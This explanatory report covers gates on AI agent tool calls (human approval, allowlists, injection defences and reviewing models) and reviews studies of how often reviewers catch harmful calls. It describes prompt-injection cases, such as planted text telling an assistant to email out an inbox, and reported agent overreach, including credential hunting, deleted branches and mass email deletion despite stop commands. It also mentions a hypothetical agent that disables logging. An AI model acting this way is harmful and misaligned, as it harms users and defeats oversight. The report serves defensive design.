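# Human Approval, Allowlists and Injection Controls for AI Agents: What Each Stops and Where Each Fails

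## Tool calls and the ways they go wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can take actions such as searching a mailbox, running a command, sending a message or deleting a file. The model itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, which software outside the model carries out. Programmers use agents to write and test code, and developers build them to manage email, book travel and do research on the web.

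The access that makes an agent useful also lets it do damage. An assistant that can answer messages, for example, might answer the wrong person. Developers have three main kinds of control against this. With human approval, a person allows or denies a specific call. A fixed rule is ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same call and stored state, such as a recipient allowlist, which permits sending only to listed destinations. An injection control targets only harmful calls caused by instructions that an outsider has planted in something the agent reads.

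### The agent loop

A developer gives a model tools by describing them. In the guide that OpenAI publishes for developers, each description has a name, a note on when to use the tool, and a schema that lists the arguments and their types. A tool called send_email, for instance, might take two arguments, "to" and "body". From then on the agent runs in a loop:

1. Request. The application sends the model the user's request, along with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tool descriptions and the conversation so far.
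2. Model output. The model replies with text, with one or more tool calls, or with both.
3. Tool call. The application picks out each call and reads its name and arguments. Nothing has happened yet outside the conversation.
4. Execution. The application runs the code behind the tool with those arguments.
5. Tool result. Whatever the tool returns, such as the text of a web page or a confirmation that an email went out, goes back to the model.
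6. Next step. The model reads the result along with everything before it and produces new output. The loop ends when that output contains no tool call.

The documentation for Anthropic's agent toolkit includes an example session in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, then edits one of them and reruns the tests. After these three rounds of tool calls, it reports in plain text that the tests pass. A bigger request can chain dozens, and by default the toolkit runs each round without returning control to the developer's code.

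Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." Other code runs each call, and that code can decline to do so between steps 3 and 4. In Anthropic's toolkit, a developer can register a function, called a hook, that inspects a call before it runs and can reject it. The model then receives the rejection as if it were a tool result, and typically tries another approach to the task or reports that it could not proceed.

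OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls conform to the tool's schema. If the schema requires text in the "to" field, strict mode ensures that the field contains text. It does not check whose address it is or whether the user wanted to write to that person.

### One channel for instructions and data

The model works from a context window, which holds all the text available to it during a session. The system prompt, the tool descriptions, the user's messages, the agent's own calls and all the tool results accumulate there. No partition separates instructions from other content, so a stranger's email enters the same stream of text as the user's request, and the model has to work out from wording and position which of the two to act on. An ordinary mail program keeps its code apart from the messages it displays, so it doesn't delete anything when it displays a message containing the words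 "delete everything".

Prompt injection exploits this by planting instructions in content the agent reads (an email, a web page, a file) to redirect it from the user's task. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which proposes a design rule for limiting the damage from such attacks, calls injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, also regard the problem as structural, arguing that better prompt wording will not remove it because instructions and data share one channel. They ran two open-weights models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, through 156 attack episodes each, with a check outside the model. The smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of episodes and the larger one in 84%. Both are small models, far less capable than those in commercial agents, so the figures are better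 evidence that the mechanism works than of how often it would redirect a current product.

The shared window can also cause an agent to make mistakes when nobody is attacking. When the window nears its limit, Anthropic's toolkit replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. If a user began the session with "don't touch anything from the lawyers", that instruction may be gone by the time the agent starts moving mail.

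### Four causes of a harmful call

A tool call is harmful if the user did not authorise its effect and would not want it, whatever caused the call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a second AI model allows or blocks a coding agent's calls in the user's place. It gives four reasons why an agent might make a harmful call.

The agent may overreach, meaning that it understands the task and is trying to help but does more than the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic says this behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving.

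A tool call can also go wrong through model error, when the model misunderstands the task or the effect of an action. For example, the agent might wipe a shared resource that it mistook for a test copy.

Prompt injection is the third cause. For example, an agent reads a file containing an instruction to post the project's secret keys to a web address "for validation", and follows it.

The last possibility is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. A hypothetical example is an agent that turns off logging because the logs would expose something it plans to do later. At the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that it had not seen such behaviour in practice, though it tested every model for it before release.

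The line between overreach and model error is less clear than the definitions suggest. Anthropic's log includes an agent that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a codebase) from a remote server. Anthropic counts this as overeagerness, along with an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and one that attempted to alter a production database. The deletion could reasonably be called either overreach or error, since the agent misjudged the request and also took a drastic step based on a guess.

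A tool call contains a name and arguments but no record of why the model made it. A call to delete a set of branches looks the same whether the model misread the user, went further than the task required, followed an instruction planted in a comment, or was pursuing a goal of its own. Finding the cause requires checking what the user asked for and what the agent had read.

### The enforcement point

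The enforcement point is the stage in the loop after the model proposes a tool call and before the call runs, when a check can still stop it. A gate is any check at that stage, whether by a person, a rule in code or a second model.

The idea is much older than language models. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. He and his panel worried about malicious users who were authorized to use the machine but wrote programs to get at other people's data. They proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach another program, data or a device against a list of what that program may do. The list works like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations (read, write, execute) in the cells.

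Anderson set three requirements for a mechanism of this kind. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. He showed how an existing machine, the Honeywell 635, failed them. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that check suspended, including when it was working on a user program's behalf, so the check did not always run. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would fail the third requirement, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test exhaustively.

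Aljumaily and colleagues apply this to agents by treating the model as the untrusted program and having a small piece of deterministic code authorise each action it proposes. Anderson was guarding the system against its users, but with agents, the user's request is the one trusted statement of intent, and the software acting on the user's behalf is suspect.

Three years after Anderson required that the check always run, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave that requirement its usual name, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority can change in the meantime. Both points apply to agents. A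 gate on the tool that sends email does not give complete mediation if the agent also has a tool that sets up automatic forwarding. An "always allow" button relies on a remembered result of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

A system can check every access and still allow a harmful one. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives an example, which Hardy calls a nearly true story, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so staff gave it a licence to write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write, so the debugging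 output overwrote the billing records.

The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the billing records, and it was. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence from the staff, which it could not keep apart. It was supposed to use the user's authority to write the debugging output but had no way to specify this. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and permits its holder to write to it. A user would have to supply a token for the output file, and someone without access to the billing records would have no token for them.

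An agent under injection is a confused deputy again, as Aljumaily and colleagues point out. It holds the user's authority to send mail, but a stranger chooses the recipient through injected text. The agent is arguably in a worse position than the compiler, which at least received the file name as a separate input. The comparison doesn't fit the other causes of bad tool calls. An agent that emails the wrong colleague by mistake is acting only for the user, but doing the job badly.

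### An email assistant and four test calls

Meta illustrates its rule with a hypothetical Email-Bot that reads new messages, searches the inbox and sends replies for its owner. Suppose a slightly extended version can also attach files and archive or delete messages, and its user has several regular contacts, two of whom are named Anna. Four harmful calls this assistant could make are useful test cases for any control.

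1. The forwarded inbox. The user asks for a summary of unread mail. One message is spam, and its text tells the assistant to gather the private contents of the inbox and email them to an outside address. The assistant calls the send tool with that address. This is Meta's own attack scenario, and the cause is prompt injection.
2. The wrong Anna. The user asks the assistant to send a draft contract to Anna. It attaches the right file and addresses it to the other Anna, to whom the user also writes every week. The cause is model error.
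3. The tidied inbox. The user asks the assistant to tidy the inbox, and it deletes several hundred old messages that the user expected it to sort into folders. The cause is overreach, though anyone who thinks the assistant misread "tidy" could make a case for model error.
4. The false statement. Planted text in an incoming message leads the assistant to write to a colleague in accounts that the user has approved an invoice. The user has done no such thing. The cause is prompt injection, as with the forwarded inbox, but the message goes to someone the assistant has permission to write to.

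Each of these calls goes wrong in a different part. For the forwarded inbox, both the address and the contents are wrong. For the wrong Anna, only the address is wrong, and only for this file. For the tidied inbox, the choice of tool is wrong, since archiving the same messages would have been fine. For the false statement, the tool and recipient are acceptable, and only the sentence in the body is untrue. Aljumaily and colleagues describe this type as manipulation within policy, and their examples are a false report the agent was allowed to write and a permitted email containing a phishing link.

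Meta designed its rule to counter injection and lists agent mistakes among the threats the rule does not cover, so the wrong Anna and tidied inbox cases are this report's additions to Meta's example. None of the four test calls comes from a misaligned model, but such a model could produce any of them.

Human approval and fixed rules both act at the enforcement point, while injection controls act in several places. A detector scans what the agent reads for text that looks like an attack. Training makes the model less likely to obey such text. Tracking attaches a provenance label to data, recording whether its source is trusted and who may read it. Anything the agent derives from that data also carries the label.

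| Control | What it looks at | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | The proposed call as the screen displays it, plus what the person knows about the task | After the model proposes the call and before it runs |
| Fixed rule | The tool's name, its arguments and stored state, such as a list of recipients | After the model proposes the call and before it runs |
| Injection control: detection | Content that a tool returns | Before the model reads that content |
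| Injection control: training | Examples of injected text | Before the model goes into use |
| Injection control: tracking | Provenance labels on the data behind a call | From the moment the agent reads the data until a rule checks the labels at the call |

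## What human approval of a tool call is, and what it requires

Human approval puts a person at the enforcement point, to decide on one specific tool call before it runs.

The Model Context Protocol (2024), an open standard that lets applications discover and call tools offered by outside services, states that a person SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call. Its July release (2026) repeats this. In such standards, a capitalised SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for good reason, unlike MUST, which allows no exception. The protocol also lets the application decide what form confirmation takes, so a product can comply without ever asking a person.

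Two current products don't ask for human approval by default. Interactive sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now start in auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews calls. Users can still choose per-call approval, which Anthropic calls Manual mode. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer and can manage email, calendars and files. It runs commands there without approval prompts unless the user changes the settings. The project describes this default as intentional for setups with a single trusted user.

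### The approval cycle

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* sets out a complete cycle for shell commands, the typed instructions that make a computer run a program. Once the user has turned approval on, a command goes through these steps:

1. Interception. The model proposes a command, and OpenClaw compares it with the user's settings. On the strictest setting, every command needs a person's decision. On a looser one, only commands missing from an allowlist do.
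2. Pause. OpenClaw stores the command with its arguments, the folder in which it would run and the session that produced it.
3. Display. The request appears in OpenClaw's control panel, in its Mac app or in a chat app that the user has connected.
4. Decision. The user allows the command once, allows it always, or denies it.
5. Execution. After an approval, OpenClaw runs the stored command.
6. Denial. After a denial, nothing runs, and OpenClaw posts the refusal into the agent's session so that the agent stops waiting for a result.

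Some systems also let the person correct a call. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, describes two kinds of approval for agents built on Amazon's Bedrock service. In the simpler one, the agent pauses before a function runs, and the application shows the user the function's name and parameter values for a yes or no. In the other, the application receives the call itself and may change the parameters, reject the call or run its own checks. A user who spots the wrong Anna in the "to" field could then fix the address and send the email.

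After a user denies a tool call, the model often tries another approach, so the user may get a second prompt moments later for a call that does nearly the same thing.

A cycle like this protects the user only if four conditions hold.

### Code has to enforce the pause

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she reports that this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to fill the context window and trigger compaction, the shortening of older messages. The instruction to wait was lost during compaction, and the agent began deleting mail.

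Yue's screenshot shows the commands appearing in the chat, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Within three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the commands kept coming. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds of emails were lost. Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. The press accounts, including Krebs on Security (2026), all rely on her own posts and screenshots.

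Yue's instruction to the agent was text in the context window, which a model can misread, give less weight than other text or, as here, lose altogether. Her messages telling the agent to stop had the same weakness. OpenClaw describes guardrails in the system prompt as "soft guidance only" and counts approval prompts among its enforcement measures. The posts mention only the instruction, so it is unclear whether Yue had changed any approval settings.

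In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026) argue that compliance is "inherently probabilistic" when a model has to interpret and follow the rules. Their agent at IBM, CUGA, acts by writing short programs. Before a program runs, separate code scans it for calls to sensitive tools and, if it finds one, holds the program until a person confirms. In their demonstration, a reworded malicious request gets past an earlier filter and the agent writes code to delete a database, but the approval check halts it. They staged this case to show the mechanism, and their benchmark results count completed tasks, so neither measures how many harmful calls the check would stop in use.

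The agent also must not be able to change the settings that turn on human approval, which is Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof. An OpenClaw agent can change parts of its own configuration, but the tool it uses for this rejects changes to whether commands need approval.

### The person has to see the actual arguments

A person approving an email needs to see the address in the "to" field, because that is where the mail server will send it. The agent can also supply a description, such as "Sending the contract to Anna", but the same model writes both the description and the call. If the model has confused two people called Anna, the description will probably contain the same mistake. If planted text is steering the model, an attacker may have shaped the description too.

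The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before calling it, "to avoid malicious or accidental data exfiltration" (data being sent where it shouldn't go). It requires applications to treat a supplier's description of how a tool behaves as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. Otherwise, an approval prompt might label a tool as read-only when the only evidence is the tool author's own claim.

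AWS, by contrast, warns that review becomes a formality if reviewers see only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, its data sources or the likely consequences. An approval screen can follow both recommendations by keeping the call itself visible and putting any explanation by the model second. Ordinary code can also make the arguments easier to read without involving the model. For example, it could look up an address and display "Anna Berg, outside your company, last wrote in March" beside it.

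All this assumes that the display is accurate. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester quoted by Krebs on Security, found hundreds of OpenClaw installations with control pages exposed to the internet. He warned that an intruder could alter what an installation's owner sees.

### What runs has to be what the person approved

If a tool call changes after a person approves it but before it runs, the call that runs is not the one they approved. Banks had this problem before agents did. Suppose a customer enters a one-time code to confirm a €50 payment to a plumber, but malware has changed it to a €5,000 payment to a stranger. If the code only proves who the customer is, the bank will accept it and send the €5,000.

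EU payment rules prevent this through dynamic linking. The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) explains that remote payments carry a higher risk of fraud, so the customer's authentication has to be tied to an amount and a payee that the customer specified. Article 5 requires banks and other payment firms to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, so a code for €50 to the plumber can't authorise any other amount or payee. The code that the firm accepts must also correspond to the original payment.

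OpenClaw does much the same with commands. After an approval it runs the version it stored in step 2, and if the command, the folder or the session has changed since the request, it rejects the run as a mismatch. When a command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to tie the approval to that script file, and it refuses to go ahead if someone has edited the file in the meantime. (If the person edits a call before approving it, the edited version is the one that has to run.)

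It is harder to define exactly what an approval covers for a command than for a payment, though. A payment has two details that matter, whereas a program can load other files as it runs, and the approval might not cover all of them. OpenClaw describes its file check as best-effort. If it can't identify exactly one file to check, it won't run the script based on an approval.

### No answer has to mean no

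An approver may be asleep, in a meeting or without phone signal, and if the software runs a call because nobody objected in time, the gate has only delayed the harm. By default, OpenClaw blocks a command that needs approval when no approval screen is reachable, although the user can change this fallback to allow everything. When a script starts Claude Code with nobody present, Claude Code by default denies any call that needs approval, unless a rule or the developer's own code has approved it. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe action, typically blocking the call.

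Requiring approval can leave work unfinished. An agent that starts tidying an inbox at midnight may stop at the first deletion and wait until morning for approval, which gives its user a reason to loosen the setting.

### What a person knows that no list contains

A list contains only what somebody thought to write down beforehand. The user of the email assistant also has intentions she has never stated. For instance, she wouldn't send out a draft contract before her business partner had read it, but she has never thought to tell the assistant. She also knows things about the current case that aren't in the mailbox. If the other side pulled out of the deal by phone an hour ago, the contract shouldn't go even to the right Anna.

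People seem reluctant to settle such cases in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 people from outside the software industry set standing rules for a simulated assistant. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Some people may have chosen "ask" because it committed them to the least. Wanting to decide case by case also doesn't show that people decide well, since they often approve calls that go beyond the task.

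Yan also distinguishes the actions a task authorises from the decisions a person wants a say in. A user who asks for an airport ride has authorised the agent to pay for one, but may still want to see the price first. An approval prompt lets them do that without anyone having to write a rule about airport rides.

### Approving a call, a plan or a standing permission

Products use the word "approve" for several things that protect the user to different degrees.

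In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies a project and writes a plan, and its edits normally stay blocked until the user approves the plan. The user can then review each edit or let auto mode take over, in which case approving the plan may be the last decision the user makes before the work is finished. A plan describes calls that the model has not written yet. A user who reads "Clear out old newsletters" can't tell which messages the agent will count as newsletters, or whether it will archive or delete them.

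A standing permission also covers tasks that the user hasn't thought of yet. When someone picks "always allow" in OpenClaw, it adds an entry to the allowlist, and matching commands then run without a prompt. An entry that names only a program covers that program with any arguments. AWS points out that such permissions move human judgment to the moment of granting, when the person has seen only the current call. It advises tying each permission to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, making it revocable, and never granting one for a whole type of operation. Once granted, a standing permission works as a fixed rule, even though a person created it by answering a prompt. OpenClaw can also be set to prompt every time, whatever the user has allowed before.

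A notification shows the user that a call is running or has finished, but doesn't stop it. Yue could read the commands in the chat as they ran, but her mail still disappeared.

Reviewing an agent's action afterwards works when the user can undo it, which they can't do with an email sent to the wrong person. Claude Code has a mode that lets the agent edit files in the project folder without prompts, for people who would rather review the changes later. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code, so they can usually undo a bad edit. But the mode also lets the agent delete files in that folder without asking, and some files have no earlier version to restore.

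### What an attentive person still misses

Even a person who reads every prompt with care will approve some harmful calls, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

A fraudster may replace the bank details on an invoice from a regular supplier. The assistant then proposes a payment with the right supplier name, the right amount and the fraudster's account number. All the arguments are on the screen, but few people know their suppliers' account numbers by heart. Dynamic linking doesn't help either, because it ensures that the money goes to the payee the customer agreed to, and the customer agreed to the fraudster's account. To find the change, someone would have to check the number against another source, such as the last payment or a phone call to the supplier.

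Other calls are shown in full, but the person still can't tell what they will do. A shell command can run to many lines and refer to scripts stored elsewhere. In Yue's screenshot, one command includes the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old", and a reader couldn't tell from that how many emails it would delete. OpenClaw can highlight the parts of a command in its approval prompt, which makes the text easier to scan but doesn't explain what the command will do. Agents like CUGA that act by writing programs have the same problem, since a program may work out its arguments only as it runs. The person can then see which tools the program uses but not what it will do with them.

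Calls that are each harmless can also cause harm in combination. An assistant copies a client list into a shared folder so that a colleague can use it. A week later, for a different project, it gives an outside contractor access to the folder. Each call is reasonable and each approval prompt shows only one call, so the user approves both, and the contractor gets the client list.

Payment law partly answers this for batches. The European Banking Authority states that authentication for a batch of remote payments must be specific to the total amount and the payees. That works because someone draws up all the payments before asking for approval, although a batch may contain thousands of accounts, too many for anyone to read through. An agent usually chooses its next call after reading the result of the last one, so no complete list exists at the time of the first approval.

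### The four test calls

- The forwarded inbox: a user who has asked only for a summary will probably refuse to send the contents of her inbox to an address she has never seen.
- The wrong Anna: the name, the file and the wording all look right, so the user will catch the mistake only if the prompt displays the full address and she checks it.
- The tidied inbox: the user can stop this one if the prompt appears before the first deletion and makes clear that the messages will be deleted and not archived.
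- The false statement: the user knows that she never approved the invoice, so she can catch the lie as long as the prompt shows the whole message and she reads it to the end.

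## How often people and reviewing models catch a harmful call

A prompt that shows the full address and the whole message protects the user only if she reads it. In 2026 several groups measured how often people stop a harmful call and how they compare with a reviewing model like the one behind Claude Code's auto mode. Either kind of check has a miss rate, the share of harmful calls it lets through, and a false alarm rate, the share of harmless calls it stops. Neither rate is of much use alone, because a user who denies every call has a miss rate of zero but gets no work out of the agent.

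### One dangerous command in a routine session

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026. Its announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), includes a test comparing people with the model. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

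The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Only auto mode stopped 800 of them, only the testers stopped 6, both stopped 137, and neither stopped 110. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

With this many participants, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two points either way. But the figure may not apply to ordinary work, because the testers had no stake in the code and may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a vendor's test environment could do much harm. They were also paid to get through a session, which gave them a reason to keep clicking. Programmers working on their own files would probably refuse more often, though nobody knows how much more.

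The swapped prompt could bias the result the other way, because a command unrelated to the task should stand out, and Anthropic describes these commands as clearly dangerous. Real harmful calls tend to look like part of the task, as the email to the wrong Anna does, so people may catch fewer of them. Unrelated commands are also easy for the model to catch, because it is instructed to look for commands that don't fit the user's request.

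Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either side in this study, so the 89% needs to be read with false alarm figures from other tests. The fall from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to tiredness, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is safer than constantly asking people to click OK. He notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about injected instructions. The participants are described as "paid developers" in the caption of a chart he reproduces, but as testers in the text of the announcement. The difference matters because a developer is more likely to recognise a destructive command. No outside group appears to have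 repeated the study.

### What users approve in their own work

Outside the study, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. The high rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 calls are harmless, approving those 97 is correct, and Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The company compares this with the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, of which users reject 39%. Users evidently read the plans, but they often reject one because they want the work done differently. Measuring how many harmful calls users miss would require counting the harmful calls they approved. The 97% also excludes people who no longer answer prompts, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that doesn't show them.

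Anthropic came closer to such a count by examining real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

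These were real users working on their own code, which answers the main objection to the tester study, but they chose their own mode. People may keep manual approval for riskier work, such as changes to a live database, in which case manual-approval sessions would contain more serious harm even if both checks were equally good. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often ordinary sessions go wrong. The grader was also a model, and it may interpret users' requests in a similar way to the reviewing model.

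Programmers report reviewing requests more carefully than either set of figures suggests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Most (76.6%) said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others. Anthropic's testers, who were different people in a different setting, approved 86% of the commands that should have triggered such a check.

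### Overreach in a simulated day

Yan, whose participants set standing rules for a simulated assistant, also tested how well those rules worked. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised the same scripted day of email, an airport trip and the paperwork afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading the user's private messages. Every prompt described the action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved.

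One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a model had judged each action beforehand and either allowed it or passed it to the person. A third group of 35 set "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance.

| Who decided | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, on every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model first, then the person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
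| The person's own standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The first group also refused about 6% of the actions that the tasks required, and the second group about 3%.

The second row reflects people's decisions, not the model's. The model passed all 7 overreach actions to the person, along with 3 of the 11 required ones. It could not block anything, so each overreach action that ran in that group ran because a person approved it.

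After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found that people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the second group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The rules let little overreach through automatically. Of the group's 245 overreach actions, "allow" rules ran 15 and "never" rules stopped 31. The other 199 triggered prompts, because most of the rules were set to "ask", and people approved 133 of them (67%). People who had to review every action approved 40%. If the rule-writers had approved prompts at that rate, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the group that reviewed every action.

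Selection could explain some of the difference, but not much. Someone who chose "never" for private data saw no prompts about it, so the prompts that remained went to more permissive people. Suppose the person would have denied all 31 actions that were automatically blocked and approved all 15 that ran automatically. If the rule-writers' overall approval rate had then matched the first group's, they would have approved about 42% of their prompts, still far below 67%.

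The experiment doesn't show why they approved so many. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt the limits were already in place. All three groups reported a high sense of control, including the one that blocked the least. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later than everyone else, but the difference is just as large without them, at 25 points.

An approved overreach action isn't always harmful, since the user might want it. The overreach action people approved most often was a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of the first group let through. The call wasn't part of the task, but plenty of travellers would be glad of it. Excluding it raises the first group's block rate to 68%.

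Preference doesn't explain every approval, though. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about what an assistant should do. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" for an overreach action was later prompted to approve it, and in 24 of those cases they did. Participants had no money or data of their own at risk, which may have made approving easier.

### Why people miss what is on the screen

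When Yan asked people about every action, they blocked about 60% of overreach, but Anthropic's testers refused only 14% of plainly dangerous commands. The tasks differ in too many ways for a single cause to explain the gap. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, suggests that habituation, the rarity of harmful calls and automation bias probably contribute.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that recurs without consequences. A user approves a prompt, nothing bad happens, and the next prompt looks much the same. The best measurement of it here is the fall from 17% to 5% in the tester study. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and people tend to underreport such changes. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".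 Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, so they finished long before the point where Anthropic's testers did worst.

Rarity can make people miss harmful calls even when they aren't tired. People who almost never find what they're looking for come to expect that it isn't there, and look less thoroughly. When a session contained only one dangerous command, Anthropic's testers caught it only about 17% of the time, even early in the session. In Yan's first group, 7 of the 18 prompts were overreach, and people caught 60% of those.

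That contrast fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Neither experiment varied how common the bad calls were while keeping everything else the same, and a sentence about a lounge pass is easier to judge than a shell command. The effect may also have a limit, since people in Yan's second group, where 7 of every 10 prompts were overreach, did no better than when 7 of 18 were. If rarity matters, a more reliable agent makes its user a worse reviewer, because the user sees fewer mistakes and has less reason to look for them.

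Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In Yan's second group, the model had already handled the actions it classified as safe, so people had reason to look harder at the prompts they received. They still approved 46% of the overreach actions, compared with 40% in the group that had no model. Some may have assumed that a system that sorted the actions would not show them a bad one. This is the weakest evidence of the three, because the difference is small and Yan's statistical tests compared each group only with the rule-writers. In the survey, 57% said they were more willing to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its maker, and 55% when they knew that other safeguards limited risky actions.

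### How a reviewing model decides

A model's attention doesn't wear out over a session, which is much of the case for using one. Anthropic described how auto mode sorts calls when it introduced the feature in March 2026:

1. Calls that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do calls that match narrow rules set by the user, although auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.
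2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because programmers can inspect and undo them later.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, goes to the reviewing model. In the first stage it gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage allows the call, it runs. If not, the model gets the same material again for a second stage and reasons in writing before it decides.

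In both stages the model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, since either could contain text that persuades it to approve a call.

Its instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as deleting data in bulk, sending internal data outside, switching off logging or skipping a required check on a shared system. They also allow some exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists as necessary. Anything the agent decided on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not permit a mass deletion.

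A blocked agent can try a safer route, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person.

The same design would work better on some of the email assistant's test calls than on others. A reviewing model would have good reason to stop the assistant from sending the inbox to an outside address when the user asked for a summary, or from deleting hundreds of messages when the user asked it to tidy up. It could also detect that the user had never mentioned approving an invoice. An email to the wrong Anna would be much harder to catch. Under Anthropic's instructions, the model should block similar guesses, such as when a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. But a model that applied this rule to "send the draft to Anna" would stop emails to the right Anna as often as emails to the wrong one.

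### Error rates in Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic tested auto mode in March on 10,000 real calls by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it shouldn't go.

| | Harmless calls stopped | Real overreach missed | Artificial data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

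The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through some harmful calls that the first stage had stopped. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because a check that stopped one harmless call in twelve would be hard to work with.

It calls the 17% "the honest number", since those cases came from agents that were really trying to help. But with only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only overreach that somebody noticed, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The model may be worse at catching harm that people missed.

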